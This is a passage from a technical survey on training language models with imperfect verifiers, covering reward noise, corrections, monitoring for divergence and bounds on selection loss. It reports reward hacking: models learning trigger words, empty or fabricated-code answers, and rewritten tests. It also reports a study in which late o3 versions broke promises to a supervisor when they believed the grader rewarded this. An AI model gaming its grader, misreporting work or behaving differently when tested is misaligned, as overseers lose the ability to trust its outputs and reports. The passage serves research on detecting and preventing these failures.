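| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at zero is clear, but the runs lasted only 1,410 steps, so they can't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one.

At a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. This is more likely due to σ early in training than to how fast errors disappear late in training, which Rad and colleagues relate it to. By their own formulas, errors disappear faster at that late stage with a verifier that never rejects right answers. When a model is right 12.8% of the time, the verifier with many false positives accepts 74% of its answers, and σ is 0.44. The verifier with many false negatives accepts only 4%, and σ is 0.19. Dividing J by σ gives advantage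 gaps of 0.68 and 1.56, which are 23% and 52% of the gap with a perfect verifier. The actual improvements were 22% and 40% of the improvement with clean rewards.

This calculation is only a rough guide. It treats all problems as equally hard, and it predicts 52% for the run with a J of 0.7, which achieved about 73%. But it does suggest that false positives are not always worse. The formula gives the two verifiers the same speed at 50% accuracy, and above that the one with many false positives should be faster.

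### Flipping whole questions

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on maths problems and, for a random share of questions, reversed the rewards of all the answers to that question. With 40% of questions flipped, so that J was only 0.2, accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% with clean rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, training collapsed.

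Other models tolerated less noise. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when rewards were flipped on 30% of questions, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weaker reasoning, which also limited its results with clean rewards.

A second experiment in the study suggests why Qwen did so well. Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "first, I need to", without checking its answers. Accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, though it later fell because the model reasoned for so long that it ran out of space before answering. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on knowing which answers were right. Training on accurate verdicts raised the peak by another 5.6 points, and flipping the verdicts on 40% of questions removed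 3.8 of those points, or about two thirds. A task on which a model can improve only by learning from correct verdicts would be a harder test of how well training tolerates wrong ones.

Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips of individual answers to have little effect on final performance. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found the opposite with GRPO. They trained models on short Python tasks with three unit tests each, where the reward is the share of tests passed, and flipped 10% of test results in four ways. The table gives the best reward on 90 held-out tasks, measured without noise:

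| What a flip reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests for all answers in a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for all answers in a group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test for one answer | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flipping the rewards of whole groups lowered scores by 0.5 to 1.4 points, while flipping rewards within a group lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the pattern was the same in both models.

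Reversing all the rewards in a group flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − p) × A + p × (−A), or (1 − 2p) × A, where A is the clean advantage. Since both error rates equal p, 1 − 2p is J. In every group, right answers are still rewarded differently from wrong ones, and in most groups they get the higher reward.

Flipping the rewards of single answers can create differences between answers that should be rewarded equally. Suppose all eight answers to a hard question are wrong. The model learns nothing from the question if the rewards are correct or if all eight are reversed, because the rewards are equal in both cases. But if the verifier wrongly accepts each answer with a probability of 10%, there is a 57% chance that it accepts at least one. If it accepts exactly one, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65, larger than the 1.73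 for each right answer in the earlier example. Over many questions the effects of these errors cancel out, because no particular wrong answer benefits more than another, but they make training more erratic.

As noise at the level of whole groups increased, Qwen3 8B's average reward late in training stayed within 1 point of the clean result up to 20% flips, was 2.0 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The 95% interval for the difference at 20% flips runs from −2.9 to +1.8 points, so Plesner and colleagues do not claim to have found a safe level of noise.

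The effect of random errors also depends on the training setup. In Gupta and Joshi's experiments, randomly flipping rewards reduced performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Those runs omitted clipping, the usual limit on how far a single update can change the model. Restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points.

### Labels that are wrong every time

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes the claim that training tolerates noise. Shao and colleagues had earlier replaced a dataset's answer key with a model's own wrong answers and reported that training on the result came within 5 points of training on correct answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these supposedly wrong labels by hand and found that 8 were right. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the labels with these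 lists, and removed the 16.4% that were correct.

After training on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored lower than it did after training on correct labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500 and by 10.0 and 8.5 points on the competition problem sets AIME and AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Smaller shares of wrong labels lowered accuracy less, by about 1.5 points when 10% were wrong.

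Unlike a random flip, a wrong label causes the same verifier error every time. Suppose the answer key says 12 for a question whose answer is 15. The verifier always rejects 15 and accepts 12. Its sensitivity on this question is zero, and its false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that are 12. J is therefore zero if the model never answers 12, and negative if it sometimes does. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* makes the same distinction, noting that a label affects training only if the model can produce an answer that matches it.

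Zhu and Kang's wrong labels were the model's own mistakes, so the model could match them easily. During training, it earned 149% more reward on them than on correct labels, as it learned to repeat errors it already tended to make.

A verifier's average J, the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, doesn't show whether its errors are random or concentrated on particular questions. Suppose half the labels are wrong, and on those questions a third of the model's wrong answers match the label. If the model is equally accurate on both halves, the verifier accepts 50% of right answers and 17% of wrong ones, so J is 0.33. Random errors with that J would slow learning on every question. Here, J is 1 on the correctly labeled questions and −0.33 on the rest, so further training teaches right answers on the first group and wrong answers on the second. The effect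 on new questions depends on which learned behavior carries over to them.

This explains part of the conflict with Lv and colleagues. Their model had levelled off by step 150. At 128 questions per step, it had seen at most 19,200 of the 57,000 questions by then, so it had little chance to learn the same wrong verdict by repetition. Zhu and Kang's model, by contrast, went through its data three times. The correct labels that Zhu and Kang found undermine Shao and colleagues' result but not that of Lv and colleagues, because they reversed the rewards directly.

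The measured losses are also closer than the papers' conclusions suggest. Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 when they flipped the rewards on 40% of questions. Zhu and Kang found a loss of a little over 3 points with half the labels wrong. The models and algorithms differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but part of the disagreement is over whether a loss of 3 or 4 points counts as robustness.

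Neither explanation accounts for all the results. J was zero or negative on every question with a wrong label, yet training only on wrong labels did not push accuracy on MATH-500 towards zero. The trained model was about as accurate as the untrained model when each had one attempt, and less accurate when each had several. It had probably learned to give its most common answer more consistently, which helps on questions where that answer is right. Training on random whole numbers as labels left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, even though the model would rarely match such labels and so should have been almost unaffected. This may be because the few updates came from accidental matches.

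Ordinary human labeling mistakes do similar damage. Zhu and Kang examined 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found that 62% needed correction. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

### Correcting the rewards

If a developer knows the error rates, one remedy is to change the rewards so that they are right on average. The backward correction is:

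corrected reward = (reward − false positive rate) / J

It is the Rogan-Gladen formula applied to a single verdict. With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, J is 0.7, so an acceptance becomes (1 − 0.1)/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejection becomes (0 − 0.1)/0.7 = −0.14. The averages confirm that the correction is unbiased:

- Right answer: 0.8 × 1.29 + 0.2 × (−0.14) = 1
- Wrong answer: 0.1 × 1.29 + 0.9 × (−0.14) = 0

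Any single corrected reward is still wrong, and the correction multiplies the noise by 1/J along with the signal.

Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose both this correction and a forward correction, which reweights the updates. According to *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), the forward correction requires only the false negative rate. One set of weights that requires only this rate gives accepted answers a weight equal to the rate, here 0.2, and rejected answers that rate minus one, here −0.8. Right answers then have an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8, which is 0. Wrong answers average 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8, which is −0.7, or −J. On average, training therefore pushes wrong answers down and leaves right ones alone, for any false positive rate that keeps J positive.

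If a verifier never rejects right answers, these weights become 0 for acceptances and −1 for rejections, so the model learns only from rejections. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) recommends this for verifiers whose rejections are reliable but whose acceptances are not. It found that public tests for code caught 82–91% of wrong programs, while a language model checking answers to olympiad problems caught only 9–13% of the wrong ones. The language model's rejections were nearly always correct.

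Cai and colleagues found in experiments that both corrections gave better results than uncorrected training. Training with the forward correction was faster and worked better under heavy noise. They estimated the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based program had rejected. This method suits rule-based checkers because their main fault is rejecting right answers written in an unexpected format. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones.

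### Why constant error rates leave little to correct

Full group normalisation cancels the backward correction. The correction multiplies every reward in a group by 1/J and shifts them by the same amount. Subtracting the average removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor of 1/J. In the group with two acceptances out of eight, the corrected rewards are 1.29 and −0.14, their average is 0.214 and their standard deviation is 0.619. The advantages are (1.29 − 0.214)/0.619 = 1.73 and (−0.14 − 0.214)/0.619 = −0.58, the same as with the uncorrected rewards. The forward weights above cancel in the same way if the algorithm applies them to rewards before normalising.

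This holds even if error rates differ between questions, because all the answers in a group respond to the same question. The exception is a question with a negative J, where dividing by J would reverse every advantage. A developer who could identify these questions would do better to fix their labels.

The balance between questions still needs correcting. With the error rates above, noise leaves 70% of the normal advantage gap on questions the model gets right half the time, but only 45% on those it gets right 5% of the time. A method that adjusts the normalised updates can restore this balance. *Noise-corrected GRPO* does so by estimating the flip probabilities and correcting the group-based update itself, assuming that errors are random. If an algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the backward correction has the same effect as raising the learning rate by a factor of 1/J.

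Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on data where half the labels were wrong and gave it the true noise rates. It did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO. On the database task with human errors, models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected labels. A correction based only on an average error rate cannot identify which labels are wrong, so it cannot stop a model from learning them.

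A correction can have more effect in algorithms without group normalisation, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares rewards with a learned prediction instead of a group average. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) used PPO with the backward correction to train agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. A model judged from the final screenshot whether the agent had completed its task. Sumyk and Kosovan estimated this judge's error rates separately for macOS, Windows and Linux, on tasks they kept out of training, and used those rates in the correction.

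With a separate agent for each operating system, success rates rose from 8.4% to 20.3% on macOS, from 33.1% to 44.2% on Windows and from 28.3% to 43.2% on Linux. On average, these agents scored 12.6 points higher than untrained agents and 5.1 points higher than agents trained on the judge's raw verdicts. The cause of the 5.1-point gain is unclear. Part of it may come from larger updates, because the correction only stretches and shifts the rewards when each agent uses one operating system. Training on raw verdicts with a higher learning rate would test this, but the study's five configurations did not include it.

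### Estimating error rates case by case

When errors are more likely on some answers than on others, correcting them requires error rates that vary by answer. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate pair of error rates for every case when training a reward model on yes-or-no feedback about single responses, such as whether a user liked one. Feedback on a response that ignores a clear instruction is usually reliable, while feedback on a response's choice between practical advice and sympathy depends on who gives it.

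The method needs a small set of clean labels, because error rates generally can't be estimated from noisy feedback alone. One model predicts both error rates for each case from its text, and the backward formula uses them to convert each noisy label into an estimate of the true one. Training adjusts the predicted rates so that the responses and their corrected labels, taken together, resemble the clean set as closely as possible. Matching only the labels isn't enough, because the overall share of positive labels could be right even if the wrong responses had them. The reward model then trains on a loss corrected with the same rates.

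Pan and colleagues prove that this loss is unbiased if the estimated rates are correct and the two rates add up to less than 1 for every case. They report that it produces more accurate reward models than earlier methods, and that language models trained with those reward models perform better. Unlike a constant correction, theirs can change which of two answers to the same question scores higher, so group normalisation does not cancel it.

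The correction is most vulnerable to wrong error-rate estimates in the noisiest cases. If both error rates are 2%, a positive label only changes from 1 to 1.02. If the false negative rate is 40% and the false positive rate is 30%, J is 0.3 and a positive label becomes 2.33. If the false positive rate for such cases is actually 40% but was estimated at 30%, bad responses of that kind will have an average corrected label of 0.33 instead of 0. A reward model trained on those labels will consistently overrate these responses, and a language model trained on its scores can learn to write more of them.

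## Training on errors the model can learn to exploit

A model cannot learn to trigger random errors, because nothing about an answer predicts them, but many real verifiers make more predictable errors. If wrong answers with some feature always pass, training makes that feature more common. Such an error is an exploitable false positive, a wrongly rewarded output that the model can learn to produce often.

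### How training changes the error rate

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer, but also any wrong answer that contains a particular phrase. Before training, the model is right 20% of the time and uses the phrase in 2% of its wrong answers. The verifier would look excellent on a calibration set, because its sensitivity is 1 and its false positive rate is 2%, which gives a Youden's J of 0.98.

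During training, an answer with the phrase always earns a reward of 1, while other answers earn 1 only if they are right, about 20% of the time, so the model learns to use the phrase more often. Suppose the model is later right 40% of the time and uses the phrase in 90% of its wrong answers. The verifier now accepts 94% of all answers, its false positive rate is 90%, and J is 0.10. A developer who applied the Rogan-Gladen correction with the original error rates would estimate an accuracy of (0.94 − 0.02)/0.98, or 94%, when the true accuracy is 40%.

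Standard corrections assume that error rates depend only on the true state. This is reasonable for a tuberculosis skin test, because the disease doesn't change in response to the test. But training shifts a model towards the answers the verifier rewards, including those it rewards by mistake. New labels would correct the estimated error rates for the current model, but the rates could change again within a few hundred training steps.

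The incentive is also larger when the model is less accurate, and it is largest on tasks the model cannot yet do. At 20% accuracy, using the phrase raises the expected reward by 0.8, but at 95% accuracy it adds only 0.05.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

The clearest controlled evidence comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026). They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers could add chosen errors to a perfect verifier and still track the models' true accuracy. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers per question.

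They sorted the runs into four outcomes by how true accuracy developed. In the ideal outcome, the verifier makes almost no errors. In a delay, accuracy stays lower than in the ideal run for a while but ends up similar. In a plateau, accuracy improves but settles at a lower level. In a collapse, it eventually falls, often to almost nothing. The table gives the share of 500 new questions that the trained models answered correctly with a single attempt:

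| Error added to the verifier | Qwen | OLMo | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common equation format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
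| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%. OLMo's 80.0% shows that a delay can be hard to distinguish from a plateau, because a run of fixed length may end before a delayed model has caught up.

Rewarding near-misses caused a plateau because approximate answers are easier to produce than exact ones. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so most groups of four answers earned equal rewards and gave GRPO no learning signal. The models' arithmetic didn't get worse, because approximately right answers are close to right ones.

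Accepting fewer wrong answers did not always help. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near-misses, so that only overestimates or only underestimates passed. The initial false positive rate fell, but the final accuracy was worse, especially for OLMo. The models probably learned to err in the accepted direction.

### Why one keyword did so much more damage

With either keyword, a model could earn full reward by adding one word to its usual answer. With "Certainly", the models did roughly that, opening with the word and then mostly doing the sum correctly. With "python", training rewarded a whole way of answering that came with the word, and the models wrote Python-like code they could not run and made up its output.

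Egashira and colleagues measure this association with a trigger's conditional advantage. The trigger is the feature that makes the verifier err, and its conditional advantage is the average advantage of the answers that contain it, calculated with correct rewards. In the earlier group of eight answers, the two right ones each have an advantage of 1.73 and the six wrong ones each have −0.58. If the trigger appears in both right answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58)/3, or 0.96. If it appears only in wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

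The other factor is how often the untrained model already produces the trigger. To study both, the researchers trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
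| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |

Rewarding a common phrase associated with bad answers causes collapse, because each reward for the phrase also strengthens those answers. When the phrase was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. A rare phrase associated with bad answers tends to disappear, because correct answers also earn rewards and seldom contain it. A phrase associated with good answers becomes more common as those answers do, even if it is rare at first. The model then earns full reward whether or not its answer is correct, so its accuracy levels off.

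Gupta and Joshi summarise the finding as conditional advantage times initial frequency. Both factors matter, but their product doesn't rank the phrases by damage. It is −0.017 for the phrase that caused collapse, −0.008 for the harmless one, and +0.011 and +0.033 for the two that caused plateaus, so the harmless phrase falls between the harmful ones. A more accurate summary is that the sign of the conditional advantage separates collapse from plateau, while the initial frequency affects whether a harmful trigger takes hold at all.

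Both factors depend on the model as well as the verifier. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the same faulty verifier did not harm it. A developer can therefore call a verifier safe only for a particular model at a particular stage of training.

Models are also less likely to exploit a trigger that works only some of the time. When "python" worked in 80% of cases, Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. When it worked in 50%, the models no longer exploited it, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier. A likely reason is that a wrong answer with the trigger then earned an average reward of 0.5, and a model can earn more than that by doing the arithmetic once it is right over half the time.

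The main results held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a larger, 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But they come from one simple task with artificial errors, so they show which outcomes are possible but not how common each is in practice.

### Why false negatives mostly cause delay

A false negative withholds reward from a right answer, but it doesn't reward a wrong one. If the verifier rejects right answers in one format, the model earns the most reward by giving right answers in a format the verifier accepts. Learning that format takes time, but afterwards the verifier's signal is accurate.

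The initial value of J did not reliably predict whether training would succeed. Egashira and colleagues tested a verifier that rejected every right answer written in English. At first it rejected almost everything, so J was close to zero, but accuracy still improved after a longer delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write text that the language detector misclassified. With the "python" verifier, J can start close to 1 if the trigger is rare, and training can still collapse.

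There are two exceptions. If a verifier rejects all answers in a subject area, whatever their format, the model learns nothing about that subject. And when the training budget is fixed, delayed learning can lower the model's final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which correcting a rule-based checker's wrong rejections raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

### Leaky tests for code

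Natural errors don't always produce the failures seen in the arithmetic experiments. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compares two sets of tests for the same 250 Python tasks. The original MBPP tests, about three per task, always accept certain wrong programs. The second set, from a later project, adds about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B five times with each set as the reward, and fixed the main comparisons and pass criteria in advance.

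Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the leaky tests than with the stricter ones, but accuracy on other tasks was only 0.20 points lower. The 95% upper limit on that accuracy difference was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set. False positives stayed at about 15% of the rewarded programs throughout training, so the model was not learning to produce more of them.

The leaks were also predictable before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and recorded how many passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. On tasks this audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. When all 2,821 false positives were inspected, only 48% were definitely wrong programs. Many of the others failed because of faults in the stricter tests, another example of errors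 in gold labels.

The results probably differ from those of the keyword experiments because no single trick worked across tasks. A missing test rewards a mistake specific to one task, whereas "python" earned a reward on every question. In the largest group of persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, so training with these tests mostly left old errors in place rather than introducing new ones. When right and wrong programs for a task both passed, they earned the same reward, so training did not favor the wrong ones.

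The result offers only limited reassurance. Training raised accuracy on the other tasks by only about 2 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain. The models were also small. In an 800-step follow-up with two other model families, the false positive share didn't grow either, but the test for one family could easily have missed a rise of four points.

### When a more accurate verifier trains a worse model

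*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) found natural errors that a model did learn to exploit. The study first examined rule-based verifiers for mathematics, which use fixed rules to compare an answer with the answer key. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers, such as 45° when the key had π/4.

To recover some of these, the researchers had a small language model recheck every answer the rules had rejected. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with an off-the-shelf model as the checker, compared with 55.0% when trained with the rules alone.

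They then fine-tuned the small model to verify better. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But around step 450 of training with this verifier, the reward it gave jumped, while GPT-4o's assessment of the trained model's answers began to diverge from that reward and later fell steeply. The best version from that run scored 55.6%, and accuracy later collapsed. The same method did worse on science questions, where the model scored 35.9% after training, compared with 41.4% when trained with the rules alone and 36.4% before training.

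Most of the exploits were meaningless or nearly empty answers. Other judges with this weakness have caused similar failures. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which five of ten training runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly because the model had learned to submit empty answers.

Huang and colleagues had more success with a verifier that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training, and the final model was about as accurate as any of the others. This was a single setup, so the result supports choosing such verifiers but doesn't prove them safe. A verifier that works in one training run may still have weaknesses that the model being trained never found. The off-the-shelf verifier caused no collapse, yet in direct tests it accepted more than a fifth of the nonsense answers in some categories.

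*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately weakened verifiers and used an exact verifier to measure the true reward of every output. Training against a verifier that accepted too many wrong outputs lowered the true reward in every repeated run, and a second over-accepting verifier lowered it by more.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

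In their survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. They also list what researchers have tested each remedy against:

| Remedy | Errors tested | Result or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting rewards for known error rates | Random errors and wrong rejections of some formats | Failed on consistently wrong labels; untested on exploitable false positives |
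| Adding a stronger verifier | Mostly wrong rejections | Gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points |
| Retraining a judge on answers that fooled it | Exploitable false positives | Prevented all eight collapses, but new weaknesses remained |
| Repairing labels and tests | Wrong labels and leaky tests | Fixes only what an audit finds |
| Using a trusted verifier on some steps | Plateaus and collapses | Preventing collapse took every second step |
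| Penalising internal signs of cheating | Models that rewrite their tests | Cut cheating from 99.9% to 24.9% in one model |
| Combining several judges | Shared mistakes | Untested in training |

The evidence is weakest for the most dangerous errors, which are false positives that a model can learn to exploit. Only seven of the 58 studies tested a defence against them during training, each on one task or a few models. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

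Retraining the judge had the most encouraging result, reducing the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42. But when the researchers searched again for answers that fooled the retrained judges, they found some that passed 9 to 31% of the time. A stronger model or a longer run might also find such answers.

Using a trusted verifier on every tenth step also helped only partly in the arithmetic experiments. The models' progress was delayed instead of plateauing, but they kept producing the trigger because it still earned a reward on all the other steps.

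Repairing tests may bring the most benefit for the effort when errors are specific to individual tasks. Zhang calculates that fixing the 18 sets of tests that accept the most incorrect solutions would remove about half of the false positives across the 250 tasks.

### Checking for divergence during training

A developer can't find accepted errors by studying the training record more closely. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete record gives no advantage in detecting them, and that it can leave correctness impossible to determine. The record contains only the verifier's verdicts, and a wrong answer that passes looks the same there as a right one. The check therefore needs information from outside the training loop:

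1. Before training, label a sample of the model's own answers and estimate both error rates. Look for features that the wrongly accepted answers share, and test the verifier on empty and irrelevant answers.
2. Set aside questions and a trusted way of grading them, and never use either for rewards.
3. At regular intervals, grade a sample of current answers both ways. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint.
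4. Pause if the training reward rises while the trusted score stalls or falls.
5. Re-estimate the verifier's error rates on current answers, separately for each kind of task. Repair the verifier, then resume from a version of the model saved before the two scores separated.

In step 4, how the gap changes is more informative than how large it is. The leaky code tests gave inflated rewards from the start, but the share of false positives stayed flat and the leak barely reduced the model's accuracy. In the mathematics experiment, the two scores agreed closely for hundreds of training steps before they diverged.

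The check doesn't need many labels if they go to accepted answers. In the opening example, 7% of accepted answers are wrong before training and 57% later. A sample of 30 accepted answers would contain about two wrong ones before training and 17 later. A developer would need to label about 100 accepted answers for an 80% chance of detecting a smaller rise, from 7% to 15%. Measuring false negatives still requires labelling a random sample of rejected answers.

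The trusted grader must also have different weaknesses from the verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which models trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the "gold" judge. A language model is a convenient trusted grader, and the mathematics runs used GPT-4o, but people should check some of its verdicts, especially when the verifier's and grader's scores both rise unusually fast.

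### Models that learn to follow their grader

None of the exploits so far required the model to know anything about its verifier, because training reinforced whatever earned a reward. A model could also form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls reward-seeking. This is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because an obedient model and a reward-seeking one then behave identically.

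To separate them, the researchers changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning on invented documents. They started with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task that it needed a certain tool to finish, but it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

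The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had broken its promise about as often as 87% before it read any documents, so the documents had not taught it to break promises. The belief that honesty would earn a reward made it break them less often.

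Two further results suggest that the grader in particular was the cause. When the grader's preference on a harmless choice of coding style conflicted with that of users, leadership or EU law, later versions increasingly followed the grader. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted this version's style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model, although the documents never mentioned the cheating methods it had learned.

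A reward-seeking model has an incentive to exploit a verifier's error even before it has been rewarded for doing so. In the arithmetic experiments, a harmful trigger could disappear if the model seldom produced it at first. A reward-seeking model wouldn't need to find the trigger by chance, because it could read a description of the grader or accessible test files and infer which wrong answers would pass. A low initial frequency would therefore offer less protection.

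Reward-seeking also makes the trusted measure less reliable. If the model recognises the held-out questions as a test, it may give the answers it expects the evaluators to want and behave differently elsewhere. Some of the checks should therefore use ordinary tasks with no sign of grading. It is unclear how much this matters for other models. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family on mostly short coding tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the models' beliefs.

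## Proving a limit on the loss

The experiments so far show how much particular models lost to an overseer's errors. A proof can establish a limit on the loss for any model, including one nobody has trained yet, but it requires an assumption about the errors. Stronger assumptions give tighter limits but are usually harder to check.

### A limit on every error

Suppose a reward model scores answers from 0 to 1, and no score is ever more than e away from the answer's true quality. The developer picks answer A because it has the highest score, although B is truly the best. Then:

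- A's true quality is at least A's score minus e.
- A's score is at least as high as B's.
- B's score is at least B's true quality minus e.

A is therefore worth at most 2e less than B. If no score is off by more than 0.05, the loss from choosing by score is at most 0.10. The loss reaches that limit if B is worth 0.80 and A is worth 0.70, but both score 0.75 and the developer picks A.

The limit holds for any number of candidates. The same three steps, with averages in place of single answers, prove that it also holds for training that finds the model with the highest average score. An error common to all answers, such as adding 0.3 to every score, doesn't change which answer is chosen.

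No sample can reveal e, because it is a maximum over every possible answer. If 300 labelled answers all have errors below 0.05, the developer can conclude that at most about 1% of answers have larger ones. But if 1% do, 100 candidates have a 63% chance of including at least one, and selection favours it if its score is too high. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found that in many realistic cases the score and the true reward differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations.

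The same assumption gives a safety margin for agents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) considers an agent that can always fall back on a safe default action. Several overseers score the default and each alternative. An alternative's penalty is the gap between its score and the default's, summed over all overseers. The agent takes the action with the highest utility − λ × penalty, where λ sets how cautious it is.

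Suppose no alternative beats the default by more than B in utility, and error-free overseers would give every harmful action a penalty of at least κ. Setting λ to B/κ then rules out all harmful actions, provided the agent chooses the default when there is a tie. Now let s be the sum of the overseers' largest possible errors. Each overseer scores two actions, and its two errors can point in opposite directions, so the penalty can shift by up to 2s. The safe setting becomes:

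λ = B / (κ − 2s)

With B = 1, κ = 3 and ten overseers that are each off by at most 0.05, s is 0.5 and λ has to rise from 0.33 to 0.5. If κ were 1, errors could cancel the whole penalty, and no value of λ would give a guarantee. A developer can read B from the agent's utility scores and estimate κ by planting harmful actions, although real harmful actions may be subtler than planted ones. Sampling can't reveal s because, like e, it is a maximum.

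### A limit on the average error

We can estimate the average error from a labelled sample. Suppose the scores for a model's answers are off by d on average, say 0.02. Selection or training then changes how common each answer is. If no answer becomes more than C times as likely as before, each answer's contribution to the average grows by at most a factor of C, so the new average error is at most C × d.

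For best-of-n, C is at most n, as Sriraman and Block (2026) note in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n drafts, and the chance of that is at most n times its original probability. With d = 0.02, best-of-16 therefore has an average error of at most 0.32.

The average error of 0.02 also limits the loss from choosing by score instead of by true quality. Within one batch, that loss is at most the error on the chosen answer plus the error on the best one, which can't exceed the sum of all 16 errors. That sum averages 16 × 0.02, or 0.32, so the average loss is at most 0.32.

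Some errors cause a loss close to this limit. Suppose 98% of answers are worth 0.9 and score 0.9, while 2% are worthless and score 1. The average error is 0.02. Best-of-16 picks a worthless answer whenever one is among the 16, which happens 28% of the time, so the average loss is 0.25. If every score were off by exactly 0.02, the average error would be the same, but the 2e rule would limit the loss to 0.04.

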